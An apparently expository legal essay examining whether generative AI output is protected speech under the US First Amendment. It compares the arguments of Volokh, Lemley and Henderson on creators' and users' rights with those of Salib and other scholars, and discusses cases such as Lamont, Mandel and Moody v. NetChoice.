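# Volokh, Lemley and Henderson on whether AI output is protected speech

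## The legal question and the article's answer

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars government from abridging the freedom of speech. Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT produce text, images and sound in response to users' prompts, and much of this output looks like speech although no person wrote it. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Volokh, Lemley and Henderson argued that the First Amendment probably limits what government may do about this output, chiefly because of the rights of the people who read it and use it to speak. Their main critic, Peter Salib, replied in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that AI output is nobody's protected speech. Salib teaches law at the University of Houston and advises the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

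### What the First Amendment restrains, and how strictly

Only government can violate the First Amendment. A company that trains its own chatbot to refuse questions about elections breaks no constitutional rule, but a state that orders the refusal may well break one. Government here includes the courts. In *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), an Alabama jury had awarded a public official $500,000 over factual errors in a newspaper advertisement, and Alabama defended the award as the outcome of a private dispute. The Supreme Court held that a state court uses the state's power when it awards damages under state law, whether or not a legislature wrote that law. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) applies this point to chatbots, whose developers already face nearly 100 liability cases by one tracker's count.

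Courts allow some restrictions on speech, although the First Amendment reads like an absolute ban on them. They first identify the kind of law at issue, then apply the test for that kind.

If a city bans punk rock, the ban is content-based, meaning that it restricts speech because of its subject or message. It must pass strict scrutiny, so the city has to show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. If the city instead caps the volume of all concerts after ten at night, the cap applies regardless of what anyone plays. It therefore faces only intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and a rule that does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. A noise limit does fall harder on a punk band than on a Mozart concert, as Salib points out, but the band can still play in the afternoon or turn down the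 amplifier, while a ban would stop it from playing punk at all.

Under rational-basis review, the most lenient test, a law passes if it has some conceivable reasonable ground. Courts usually apply this test to ordinary rules for trades. Although auctioneers talk for a living, a federal appeals court used it in 2025 to uphold a state's licensing law for online auctions (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites*, 2025). Courts also apply it to laws that restrict only unprotected speech, such as fraud or obscenity.

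The choice of test often decides the case. Texas requires commercial websites to check their visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual content harmful to minors. A trial court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement, but an appeals court applied rational-basis review and let it stand. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court held that both courts had used the wrong test, applied intermediate scrutiny, and upheld the law by six votes to three. The majority had a practical reason for avoiding strict scrutiny, which in its view is effective only if it is "almost always fatal in fact". That description is somewhat overstated, since Salib cites a count of federal decisions in which a fair number of laws survived strict scrutiny, and the three dissenters thought Texas's law might have survived it too.

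A Colorado law forbade counsellors to try to change a young client's sexual orientation or gender identity. According to *The First Amendment in Therapy*, a commentary in the Syracuse Law Review, two lower courts classed such counselling as professional conduct and upheld the law under minimal scrutiny. The Supreme Court reversed by 8 to 1 in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Kaley Chiles, the counsellor who sued, only talked with her clients, so the law as applied to her restricted speech based on viewpoint. SCOTUSblog reported that the justices strongly hinted the law would fail strict scrutiny when the lower courts applied it.

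Laws about AI output tend to regulate content, because that is mostly what worries lawmakers. In Salib's example, a rule that lets a chatbot explain how to make bubble bath but not how to make a toxin has to refer to what the chatbot produces. That rule faces strict scrutiny if output is fully protected speech, but the government has far more room to regulate if output has less protection.

### Three questions in one

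The question of whether AI output is "protected speech" combines three issues that must be answered separately: whether it is speech, whose rights protect it, and how strong the protection is.

A recent lawsuit shows that whose First Amendment rights are at stake and whether AI output is speech are separate questions. A fourteen-year-old boy took his own life after months of exchanges with a companion chatbot, and his mother sued the company behind it, Character Technologies. *The Listener's First Amendment* recounts that Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' First Amendment rights, but was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

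Some lawyers prefer not to ask whose rights are at stake. Volokh and colleagues observe that the First Amendment protects "speech" and not just speakers. The law professor Jane Bambauer, speaking with Volokh on the Hoover Institution's *AI And Free Speech* podcast, prefers to ask what the government is trying to prevent. In her view, the First Amendment applies if the feared harm comes about through communication. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, considers and rejects a similar shortcut, arguing that a law cannot violate the Amendment without violating somebody's rights. This seems the safer reading, and it is compatible with the argument of Volokh and colleagues, who do identify the people whose rights are at stake.

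Most of the disagreement with Salib is over how strong the constitutional protection should be. Salib denies that AI output is protected speech but grants that people have a constitutional interest in listening to it and in using it as a tool for their own speech. In his view, laws that burden those activities would face intermediate scrutiny or something milder. Volokh and colleagues say little about which test should apply. They allow that output closely tied to personalised advertising might get the weaker protection given to commercial speech, and that the government might be able to require some disclosures.

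Nobody in this debate thinks that protection would make AI output immune from legal liability. Volokh said on the Hoover Institution podcast that it would get no more protection than human speech, so a libel is still a libel when a chatbot writes it. Sunstein makes the same point about bribery, extortion and false advertising.

### A nine-page sketch

*Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, a nine-page article, appeared in the Journal of Free Speech Law in August 2023. Eugene Volokh of UCLA and Mark Lemley of Stanford were established law professors. Peter Henderson, the third author, was finishing a joint course in law and computer science at Stanford before taking up a post at Princeton. The article cites a 2012 paper on First Amendment protection for search results, which Volokh co-wrote and Google commissioned.

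The tone is modest. Asked whether the First Amendment covers AI output, the three authors are "inclined to say yes", they offer to "sketch the outlines" of an analysis, and their conclusion says "likely". They offer three grounds:

1. Creators' right to speak: the companies and people who build an AI system shape its output through their choice of training data and through human feedback, so the output may count as their speech, much as a newspaper is its publisher's.
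2. Users' right to listen: people have a right to receive information and ideas, and a law that restricts AI output interferes with it even if the source of the output has no rights at all.
3. Users' right to speak: people draft, edit and do research with AI, so a restriction on the tool is a restriction on what they can say with it.

Volokh and colleagues discuss the rights of AI creators first but give them the least weight. They worry that the creator argument "may prove too much", concede that it is hard to apply to output nobody could have predicted, and suggest that courts may never have to decide it. They call the interest of listeners the strongest argument. They treat the right to speak with AI as a further right of users, though the article's closing sentence mentions only "those who would receive the speech".

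Each ground is independent of the others, so a critic has to answer all three. But they need not support the same level of protection. A court could accept that AI is a useful tool for speakers and still review limits on the tool less strictly than limits on a company's own words.

### Rights for the AI itself

The list leaves out a fourth possible ground, that the AI is itself a speaker with rights. In *Siri-ously?*, the law professors Massaro and Norton (2016) argued that existing free speech theory and doctrine put "surprisingly few barriers" in the way of this idea. Courts justify free speech largely by its benefits to people other than the speaker. It supports democratic culture and helps people find the truth. A sufficiently advanced machine could do both. If it also had desires or emotions, the argument from a speaker's autonomy might apply to it too. The law already gives speech rights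 to corporations, which are not human either.

The claim was conditional, and the authors called the outcome possible but not inevitable. They also thought the same theory would let government regulate machine speech in the interest of human listeners. In a sequel, *SIRI-OUSLY 2.0* (2017), Massaro, Norton and Kaminski said explicitly that they were making no claim about the state of technology. They used "strong AI", hypothetical machines that can actually think, to show how little the doctrine depends on the speaker being human.

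Volokh and colleagues take one paragraph to reject the idea that AI programs engage in self-expression, because "as best we can tell, they have no self to express". They say the programs generate text automatically from their training and a prompt, and that people who say an AI "hallucinates" are talking as if it had a mind, which the authors admit to doing themselves.

This claim is about machines, and a later machine could prove it false, so Volokh, Lemley and Henderson hedge it. On the Hoover Institution podcast, Volokh set aside the case of an AI self-aware enough to count as a person. Salib's answer does not depend on what goes on inside the machine. He notes that everything Massaro and Norton say about the value of AI speakers is already true of Belgians, who contribute to democratic culture, seek the truth and have autonomy worth respecting. But Belgians in Belgium have no First Amendment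 rights, because the Constitution does not give rights to foreigners outside American territory. Within that territory, it gives none to orcas or elephants, however intelligent. Corporations' speech rights derive from those of the people who make them up, so they do not show that something nonhuman can hold such rights independently of humans.

According to Salib, the line belongs there because speech can do harm as well as good, so a state that grants the right to free speech must also be able to impose duties on those who hold it. Extending the right to AI would raise problems that no earlier extension did. For example, if an AI may take part in self-government by speaking, may it also vote, and does each copy get a vote? If it loses a First Amendment case, may a copy of it sue again?

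Salib's argument is the better of the two as a prediction of what an American court would do today, because it holds even if some AI does have a self. There is little precedent on nonhuman speakers, though. Sunstein could find only one case about an animal's speech rights, a 1983 dispute over whether Blackie the Talking Cat needed a business licence, and the court dealt with the cat's rights in a footnote. Salib's argument also doesn't refute Massaro and Norton on theory, since he agrees with them that AI speech could serve First Amendment values and accepts that the law could change.

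By 2023 hardly anyone was arguing that AI itself literally has First Amendment rights. Benjamin Wittes, writing in the online legal publication Lawfare that March, announced the first machines with First Amendment rights, but told readers not to take the sentence literally. Rozenshtein (2023), in *ChatGPT and the First Amendment*, replied within days that any talk of ChatGPT's rights should be understood to mean that the law should limit the government's power over ChatGPT in order to serve First Amendment values. Sunstein, who circulated a draft that April, compared AI to a toaster, which has no rights. He argued that a law forbidding AI to produce negative statements about the president would still be plainly unconstitutional, because it would violate the rights of the people who interact with the AI.

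Volokh and colleagues cite that draft as taking a view similar to their own, and they were not the first to base protection on listeners. They were more definite about it than Sunstein, whose published version still lists the rights of AI's listeners among the unanswered questions. They also clearly ranked the company's rights below the user's, which not everyone did. Wittes, as Salib quotes him, thought OpenAI "indistinguishable from the New York Times Company for First Amendment purposes". Rozenshtein thought protecting ChatGPT for its owner's sake was potentially disastrous, because the government would then have to justify every regulation as an infringement of OpenAI's own rights.

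## Whether AI output is the speech of the company that made it

The argument from the creator's rights starts from companies' freedom of speech. The Supreme Court held in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978) that speech does not lose its protection just because it comes from a corporation, and in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) that government may not suppress political speech because the speaker is a corporation. Volokh and colleagues add that AI companies shape what their systems produce. A company chooses the training data, fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, and has people rate its answers so that it learns to give the kind they prefer. Some developers also write a "constitution", a list of principles that guides this training.

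Like AI companies, newspaper publishers shape words they do not write. They hire reporters and set up procedures, hoping to produce reliable news, much as an AI company chooses data and fine-tunes its model, hoping to produce reliable answers. Volokh and colleagues see no reason why the legal analysis should differ when a company works through algorithms instead of staff.

Volokh and Donald Falk made the same comparison for search results in 2012, in a paper that Google commissioned. As Salib recounts, the law professor Stuart Minor Benjamin argued in 2013 that a search engine which favours pages with many links pointing to them expresses its programmers' view that links are a sign of quality. Tim Wu, another law professor, objected that programmers mostly want a search engine to do something, not to say something. Search results were still an easier case than AI output, because Benjamin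 could point to a rule that a person had written, whereas a language model acquires its rules for picking words in training.

### The authors' own doubts

Volokh and colleagues worry that an argument based on influence over speech would prove too much. A corporation influences its own speech whenever it hires or fires someone, or makes a business decision that leaves it more money to spend on speaking. Presumably the First Amendment does not protect all of those decisions, so influencing speech cannot be enough for protection. They also note that people are less directly involved in AI output than in ordinary corporate speech, since a model can generate text that nobody at the company has written or seen.

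Salib attributes a firmer view to Volokh, Lemley and Henderson. He writes that they suggest output will be the creator's speech in many "common" cases, and later that they conclude it often is. The word "common" comes from a footnote, where they write "This is now common practice." The footnote is attached to a sentence about small groups or individuals who meticulously craft a model to reflect their personal views, and there they say only that such a model "may well be a conduit" for those people's ideas. Salib's reading has some basis, because the footnote's examples are papers about tuning general-purpose assistants, one of them from OpenAI. A reader could infer that ordinary tuning is enough to make output the company's speech. But Volokh, Lemley and Henderson don't say so, and they immediately warn of "murky line-drawing" over how much human involvement is enough.

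Salib objects to the claim that AI output is usually the company's speech. His objections are much weaker against the claim that some of it might be.

### Whether shaping output amounts to speaking

The law professor Dan Burk compares AI output to patterns in clouds, or to the sound people hear in a seashell. We may find meaning in them, but nobody put it there. Before ChatGPT appeared, Lawrence Lessig of Harvard argued that speech produced by an algorithm does not belong to the algorithm's makers if no individual meaningfully programmed the substance of that speech in advance. He thought ordinary doctrine, applied unthinkingly, would probably protect such speech, and he took this as a reason to rethink the doctrine.

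Burk's comparison with clouds goes too far, because developers design language models to produce text that people understand, and train them to produce some kinds of text and avoid others. Volokh and colleagues make this argument. It answers Burk's comparison but not Salib, who accepts that developers influence output but denies that this makes it their speech.

According to Salib, a person speaks through software only if they have a message and work to make the program convey it. His example is *Papers, Please*, a video game in which the player is a border agent in a totalitarian state. The designer might leave some scenes to chance, but would take care that none of them showed the regime as humane and wise. The makers of GPT-4, by contrast, wanted a system that could discuss practically anything. It can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, though OpenAI's engineers presumably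 had nothing they wanted to say about them. Similarly, if Anthropic's chatbot Claude names Paul as its favourite Beatle while its creators all prefer George, they have no reason to consider that a fault.

Salib thinks that fine-tuning makes little difference, because the values or style it instils are too general to amount to a message. His analogy is a mother who teaches her child to be kind. When the child says "I love Aunt Jennifer", the mother is pleased, though she can't stand Aunt Jennifer herself, and nobody takes the words for hers. Salib's argument doesn't depend on the limits of current techniques. He finds it plausible that even an exact digital copy of someone's brain, which always said what that person would say, would be a separate speaker. He allows that the act of tuning might be expressive, for instance when a human rater marks an answer as harmful, but he is inclined to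 compare the rater to a factory worker who rejects a faulty brake part.

A weakness of the analogy with the child is that a child has speech rights of her own, so her words belong to her, while a chatbot has no such rights. This removes the most obvious reason for saying that the chatbot's words aren't the company's, though it doesn't make them the company's.

### What a corporation can claim

A company might try to avoid the problem by claiming the output as corporate speech, without pointing to any employee who meant it. Wittes reasoned roughly this way when he compared OpenAI to the New York Times Company. On a FIRE podcast recorded in 2024, *Does artificial intelligence have free speech rights?*, he said that freedom of the press meant Benjamin Franklin was free to operate a press, not that the machine itself was free, and that a company operating a talking machine is in the same position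 as Franklin. Wittes called his article exploratory and its conclusion "repulsive", but thought that existing doctrine led there unless the courts changed it.

Salib's objection to corporate speech rights depends on the fact that Franklin's press printed words someone had already written. Suppose a group of pastors write an appeal for civil rights and form a newspaper company to print it. If the company had no speech rights, a court could punish it for printing words that the pastors could safely have handed out themselves. Corporations can therefore assert the rights of the people who make them up, but on Salib's reading they can't assert any others. He cites a 2020 decision in which the Supreme Court held that the foreign affiliates of an American organisation had no First Amendment rights because the foreigners who made them up had none. He adds that no justice has ever endorsed the view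 that a corporation can bring a free speech claim that no human being could.

*Bellotti* fits this account less well. The Court relied partly on the public's access to discussion and information, and Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, reads the case as protecting corporations because what they say contributes to public discourse. If Mei is right, a corporation's speech may deserve protection even if no individual is speaking through it. But then the protection rests on what the public gains from hearing the speech, not on the company's interest in expressing itself. Salib's point also depends on his earlier one, because if some people at an AI company do speak through its model, the company can assert their rights in the ordinary way.

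### What the justices asked in *Moody v. NetChoice*

The Supreme Court has not decided whether a chatbot's words are its maker's speech, but four justices have raised a related question. *Moody v. NetChoice* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The majority said that a platform engages in protected editorial activity when it selects and ranks posts for a feed such as Facebook's. But it sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered the full range of services the laws covered.

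Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed, but wondered how far the reasoning extends when software does the selecting. She began with an easy case, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials*. If people at a platform decide to remove posts that promote a certain candidate, and build an algorithm to find them, the First Amendment protects their judgement even if the algorithm does most of the deleting. She then imagined that the owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and let a language model determine what is hateful, and asked whether a human being has still made an expressive choice. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, quoted a remark that even the programmers who create AI models don't really understand the models' decisions, and asked, "Are such decisions equally expressive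 as the decisions made by humans?"

The justices left these questions open, and had raised them about content moderation, where software sorts posts that people have written. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, accepted that one could raise similar doubts about software that composes text. He answered that "someone creates AI programs". Developers curate the data, fine-tune the model and add safeguards to fit their own preferences and ideology. Some go to great lengths to prevent hate speech, while others advertise their models as "uncensored". He concluded that AI programs seem likely to create speech based at least in part on their creators' outlook, and that the companies have a claim to the same rights as a publisher who sets a newspaper's editorial direction.

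This argument is stated more confidently than the one in the 2023 article, without the worry about proving too much, although Volokh still thinks that users' rights are the stronger ground. It still relies on influence, so Salib's mother-and-child example remains an objection. It works better for rules that a company deliberately imposes. If a developer decides that its chatbot must not endorse political candidates and trains it to decline, the refusals look like Barrett's easy case, in which people choose and software carries out the choice, though most answers are closer to her harder case.

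### Certainty and editorial control

Some lower courts, including the one in the Character Technologies case, have treated Barrett's question as if it were a rule. Two more recent works take opposite sides on whether they should. In *Speech Certainty*, Austin and Levy (2025) offer a theory that would make her doubt a firm limit. They argue that the First Amendment has only ever protected speech whose speaker knows the words when she speaks them, even if she chose them badly or her audience misunderstands them. In their view, a programmer who writes explicit rules has this certainty, even if the rules include an element of chance, but one who trains a model does not, because the model forms its own rules and works by probabilities. If a platform uses such a model to filter out hate speech, some will get through, and the platform can't know when, where or why. Austin and Levy mostly discuss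 the ranking and removal of posts, but they apply their conclusion to the output of machine learning in general, which would include chatbots.

Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, replies to Barrett that the law has never required a human choice behind each piece of output. He points out that Jackson Pollock did not know exactly where his paint would land, and that no librarian knows every opinion on the shelves. In *Hurley* (1995), the Supreme Court upheld the organisers' right to exclude a gay and lesbian group from a St Patrick's Day parade, although they let in nearly everyone else and had no single message. Barthold argues that the organisers would have had the same protection if they had excluded nobody. He considers it enough that "some human choice exists somewhere along the chain" and that the end product is expressive.

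The examples are good, but in each a person either composed the message or saw the finished work before the public did. The marchers brought their own banners, and authors wrote the library's books. Pollock could look at the canvas before anyone else did, so he would also pass Austin and Levy's test. But the first person to read a chatbot's answer is usually the user. Barthold's rule also requires so little of the company that its choices hardly matter. If a remote decision is enough, protection depends almost entirely on whether the product is expressive, and that protection is easier to explain by the product's value to readers than by the company's wish to say something.

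Barthold has better evidence in the controversy over Google's image generator, which in early 2024 produced Asian Vikings and Black Nazis when users asked for historical pictures. People blamed Google, which paused generating images of people and then changed the system. Barthold infers that the public recognised the images as the result of Google's editorial decisions. That seems right about the overall pattern, which Google could and did change, but it is less convincing about any particular image, since nobody at Google had chosen what it would depict.

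### Two test cases

Suppose someone asks a general-purpose chatbot for its favourite number, and it answers 42. Salib uses this question to argue that a model will more often express opinions its programmers reject than ones they share, since there are infinitely many numbers to choose from. Disagreement alone does little to show that the output isn't the company's speech, because newspaper editors print columns they disagree with. But an editor reads the column and decides to run it, whereas nobody at the AI company decided on 42. At most, the company decided whether its chatbot should answer such questions or explain that it has no favourites. That policy might be the company's expression, but the number isn't.

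Suppose a campaign group fine-tunes a model on its own position papers, corrects the answers until they match its platform, and puts the model on its website. Volokh and colleagues would say the model may well be a conduit for the group's ideas. Salib discusses a similar case, a model tuned to hold its creator's Buddhist values, and argues that it would still talk about the weather and the Beatles, so any intended message would be lost among unrelated output. Yet he accepts that someone who builds a bot to repost praise of Donald Trump can speak through it without choosing the wording of every post. The campaign group meets the same requirement as the bot's owner because it picked a message and worked to make the software convey it. The model's answer to a visitor's question about taxes is therefore plausibly the group's speech, even if its answer to a question about the Beatles isn't.

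Other critics allow for this result. *Intentionally Unintentional* (Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, 2025) argues that virtually none of the output of general models such as GPT-4 is protected speech, because these models have no intention to communicate. It adds that protection becomes more likely the more closely a developer directs a model towards a particular output, though an insignificant filter would not be enough. Austin and Levy's stricter theory would deny protection to the campaign group's model even if it stated the group's position correctly 99 times in 100, because the group could not be certain of any one answer. That is hard to accept when the group chose the message and the model delivered it accurately.

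The creator argument therefore works for some output but fails for most of what a general chatbot produces. A court that relied on it would have to sort a single model's answers by how closely each followed the makers' instructions, a distinction that Volokh and colleagues hoped to avoid drawing.

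## Users' rights to receive AI output and to speak with it

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson base what they call their strongest argument on the rights of people who read a chatbot's answers. Courts and scholars usually justify free speech by its benefits to self-government, the search for truth, or people's ability to form their own views. Listeners share these benefits with speakers, because voters rely on what they hear and nobody can weigh two rival ideas without access to both. The three authors therefore conclude that listeners have rights of their own, even if the source of the words has none.

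One traditional defence of free speech fits AI less well. John Stuart Mill valued hearing arguments from people who actually believe them, and a chatbot may believe nothing. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson answer that the law also protects a devil's advocate and a reporter who neutrally recounts what others think.

### Speech whose source has no rights

A state that banned the works of Aristotle or Machiavelli would violate the rights of living readers, even though several American courts have said that a person's constitutional rights end at death. Volokh and colleagues also point to corporate speech and advertising, which the Supreme Court protects largely because of their value to the public.

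Their closest precedent is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). Under a 1962 law, the Post Office held back unsealed mail from abroad that officials judged to be "communist political propaganda". It sent the addressee a reply card and destroyed the item unless the card came back within 20 days. Corliss Lamont, a publisher of pamphlets, sued over a detained copy of the *Peking Review* and won. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the law violated the addressee's First Amendment rights, without asking whether the foreign sender had any. The entry *Lamont v. Postmaster General* in MTSU's university encyclopedia calls it the first case to hold that the First Amendment includes a right to receive.

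Advertising is a weaker example because courts protect it less than other speech, which may mean that they give less protection to anything they protect for the audience's sake. Salib thinks that is the theory, though he adds that advertisements often express the advertiser's own views and receive stronger protection in practice. Volokh and colleagues instead point to two reasons the Supreme Court gave in 1976, when it struck down a ban on advertising drug prices: advertisers can check claims about their own products more easily than reporters can check the news, and the profit motive makes advertising likely to continue despite regulation.

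The authors doubt that either reason applies to most AI output, and they seem to be right. An AI company cannot easily check everything its chatbot might say about history. It also loses little by making the chatbot refuse to discuss a controversial subject, whereas a shop that stops advertising loses customers.

### How much listening counts for on its own

Salib thinks the listeners' interest is weak when it stands alone. In most cases about listeners' rights, the speaker had rights too, and the strong protection may have come from those. His main example of a case involving only listeners' rights is *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972).

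Ernest Mandel was a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to speak at Stanford. A statute denied visas to people who advocated world communism. The Attorney General could waive the ban but refused to, saying that Mandel had gone beyond the stated purposes of an earlier trip. Mandel was outside the United States and had no First Amendment rights, so the case depended on the rights of the academics who wanted to hear him. They lost by six votes to three. The majority required only a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason, not a compelling interest. Salib argues that if Mandel had been a protected speaker, a law aimed at communist advocacy would have faced at least strict scrutiny. He puts AI in Mandel's position because people may want to hear it but it has no rights, and he concludes that a genuine and legitimate reason is enough to regulate what it produces.

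Sunstein answers that *Mandel* is a special case about immigration. The Court relied on a nation's sovereign power to exclude foreigners, and Congress may be able to make distinctions there that it could not make elsewhere. The decision also came before the Court developed its modern rule against viewpoint discrimination. Sunstein emphasises that the Court recognised the academics' First Amendment interest although the government denied they had one.

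Salib replies with two more cases, the first of which is *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945). The government tried to deport a foreign union organiser who had published communist literature. He had speech rights because he lived in the United States. The Court interpreted the statute to avoid a constitutional problem, and required proof that he advocated violent overthrow of the government. Salib argues that if the immigration setting explained the Court's leniency toward the government in *Mandel*, the Court should have been lenient in *Bridges* too.

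The other case, *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), concerned prisons rather than immigration. California let prison officials refuse journalists face-to-face interviews with particular prisoners. The Court decided that prisoners had no right to such interviews, so it had only the journalists' wish to hear them left to consider. It upheld the rule because the state had a substantial reason: press attention had made some prisoners influential enough to cause serious disciplinary problems.

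Neither *Bridges* nor *Pell* shows how much legal protection listening has in ordinary life. Unlike Mandel, Bridges had speech rights and was already in the country, so the government was not using its power to refuse entry. Either difference could explain why he won. *Pell* involved another special setting, prison, and California's rule limited a way of meeting prisoners, not the ideas they could discuss.

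*Mandel* is also weaker evidence than Salib suggests. According to the official summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision, courts will not weigh the Attorney General's refusal against the interests of those who want to meet the foreigner, so the decision does not show that the Court considered those interests weak. Barthold, who defends the listener argument, does not list the case among his supporting precedents and calls it "a wash".

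Another prison case from 1974, *Procunier v. Martinez*, favours listeners. Censoring prisoners' letters infringed the rights of the people outside to whom they wrote, and that was enough to decide the case. In the 1976 advertising case, in a passage that Volokh and colleagues quote, the Court said it had found it "unnecessary to assess the First Amendment rights of the inmates themselves". Salib instead describes *Martinez* as holding that prisoners keep a right to send uncensored letters, and he sets it aside for that reason.

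*Bluman v. FEC* (2011) is an awkward case for Volokh and colleagues. A federal court upheld a ban on campaign contributions and spending by certain noncitizens, and the Supreme Court affirmed. Lawrence Lessig takes this to show that having listeners does not make all political speech protected. Volokh and colleagues reply that special rules govern foreigners' participation in elections. Defenders of the listener argument thus have to make a fair number of exceptions, for immigration, prisons and elections, though in each the government was using a power that it does not have over ordinary reading.

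### What the justices said in *Lamont*

In a footnote, Salib reads *Lamont* as mainly about forcing political dissidents to identify themselves, and therefore about privacy and compelled speech. Justice Douglas's opinion for the Court gives this reading some support. He rested the decision on the "narrow ground" that addressees had to ask for their mail in writing, and he worried that teachers without tenure and people with security clearances might not dare to send for something the government had condemned.

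Exposure was one harm, and Douglas objected that the rule would also deter people from receiving the mail. The Court struck the law down even though the Post Office had by then stopped keeping a list of people who wanted such material, which removed part of the privacy problem.

Justice Brennan's concurrence is harder to reconcile with Salib's reading. Brennan set aside the foreign senders' rights, which he thought might be a troublesome basis for the claim, and relied on the addressees' own right to receive publications. Without that right, he wrote, there would be "a barren marketplace of ideas that had only sellers and no buyers". He would have required the government to show a compelling interest even if the law limited speech only incidentally, and the government had disclaimed any such interest.

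*Lamont* is therefore a case about the right to receive, as Volokh and colleagues say, but it does not establish strict scrutiny. The majority named no test, and only two other justices, Goldberg and Harlan, endorsed Brennan's reasoning. The case is still a serious problem for Salib. The government defended the law as a way to spare people unwanted propaganda and avoid subsidising hostile governments, and it lost even though the law imposed a much lighter burden than a ban. That result is hard to explain if a legitimate reason is enough to justify a restriction whenever the speaker has no rights.

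### Whether someone must have meant the words

People wrote the *Peking Review*, and Aristotle intended to communicate what he wrote, so neither example settles whether readers have a right to text that no person composed.

The legal scholars Karl Manheim and Jeffery Atik argued in a 2023 white paper that the right to hear should cover only communications that humans generate. As Salib quotes them, AI output merely resembles its training data statistically and contains no "ideas, thoughts, views or other creative elements". On this point Salib sides with Volokh and colleagues. He replies that language models generalise from their training data and solve problems that were not in it, and that nobody can say with confidence whether they have experiences. He also thinks the law doesn't need to settle that question, because readers can test a scientific hypothesis or weigh a political claim whatever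 produced it. Volokh and colleagues likewise base the right on the communication's value to the listener.

However, an audience cannot be enough by itself to make output protected speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider the listener argument perhaps the most compelling one for protecting output, but still think that somebody must intend to communicate. They point out that a falling tree does not become a speaker because someone hears the crash. Similarly, Atkinson and colleagues say that a city may remove a rock from a park without violating the freedom of speech of a visitor who finds it profound.

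The examples of the tree and the rock have the same weakness as Burk's comparison with clouds, because developers design chatbots to produce meaningful text. A chatbot's explanation of a tax bill also contains claims that can be true or false and may be new to the reader. The examples show that some things with an audience are not speech, but not that a person must have intended each sentence for a text to be speech.

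Atkinson and colleagues raise a harder example, the smoke detector, which someone designed to convey information. If conveying information were enough for protection, they warn, the government could hardly regulate anything without a constitutional lawsuit. Volokh and colleagues do not say where protection ends. Sunstein's discussion of the Magic Eight Ball, a toy that gives stock answers to any question, suggests looking at the regulation as well as the device. He thinks a legislature could not require the toy to answer favourably whenever someone asks about the president's decisions. That requirement would favour one opinion, which a safety standard for smoke detectors does not do.

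Barthold's 2026 defence of the listener argument relies on Supreme Court decisions from 1943 to 2017. Most of them support it less than he suggests, because they involved a speaker or seller with rights, such as a Jehovah's Witness at the door or a union organiser. He admits that the Court has sometimes treated the right to hear as merely completing the right to speak.

Barthold's best use of precedent answers the practical objection that people are entitled only to whatever output remains after the government has regulated the AI company. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Court refused to let Los Angeles hold a bookseller responsible for obscenity in his books whether or not he knew of it. Such a rule would make him stock fewer books, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. Barthold argues that pressure on an AI company would restrict its users in the same way. The comparison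 holds for the effect on readers, but it assumes that AI output resembles the lawful books, which his opponents deny.

### A ban on AI criticism of the government

Volokh and colleagues consider what would happen if a state restricted AI output that criticises the government. Under the ordinary rules for protected speech, the law would almost certainly fail because it targets a viewpoint and keeps users from hearing arguments they might find persuasive. Sunstein calls the rule against viewpoint discrimination "close to irrebuttable".

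This law should also fail Salib's standard. He requires a justification that is legitimate, bona fide and "non-pretextual", and protecting officials from criticism is not a legitimate aim. He also reads *Board of Education v. Pico* (1982), a dispute over books in school libraries, to mean that the government may not restrict information for "narrowly partisan or political" reasons even where the right to receive it is weakest.

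Salib's version protects users better than *Mandel*, the precedent on which he bases it, because it includes a safeguard against pretexts that *Mandel* lacks. In that case the Court upheld a law aimed at one political doctrine and refused to look behind the Attorney General's stated reason. If courts treated AI output as the Court treated Mandel's visa, a state would need only a respectable explanation for restricting it.

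The choice of standard matters more when a state disguises its aim. Suppose a state bans chatbots from giving "misleading" accounts of its agencies and says it wants to prevent mistakes about taxes and benefits. That purpose is legitimate, so under Salib's test a court would have to decide whether it was the real one. Under strict scrutiny, the state would also have to explain why it could not require a link to the agency's own website instead. An overly broad law would then fail without proof of the legislators' motives. Volokh and colleagues seem to have such laws in mind when they mention restrictions on AI discussion of abortion or climate change that are framed as viewpoint-neutral.

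### AI as a tool for speaking

People also use AI to help them speak, which Volokh and colleagues compare to filming the police. Several federal appeals courts have recognised a right to record officials in public. A person who is recording is not yet saying anything, but the recording lets them show others what happened. The authors add that "the press" in the First Amendment refers to a technology, and that the Supreme Court has since protected film, cable television, the internet and social media. They infer that AI deserves the same full protection.

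Atkinson and colleagues object that AI output is less predictable than a camera's recording. A camera records whatever its owner points it at, but nobody expected Google's AI to suggest putting glue on pizza. Volokh and colleagues had already replied that users choose their prompts, much as a person with a camera chooses what to film. Users do choose the subject, but they have less control over the answer and may have no idea what it will contain. Mark and Scher do not think this unpredictability defeats the argument, because in their view people who mean to say something through a language model keep their protection even if the model distorts the message.

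The disagreement largely disappears once a user has read the text and decided to publish it. Atkinson and colleagues accept that using output is protected speech, and deny only that generating it is. They compare output to the black cloth in a case about students who wore armbands to protest against the Vietnam War, arguing that the First Amendment protected wearing the armbands but not making the cloth. But a law that stops a chatbot from writing something takes effect before the user has anything to publish. For such laws, Atkinson and colleagues propose a weak form of intermediate scrutiny, because limits on output are likely to affect what people later say.

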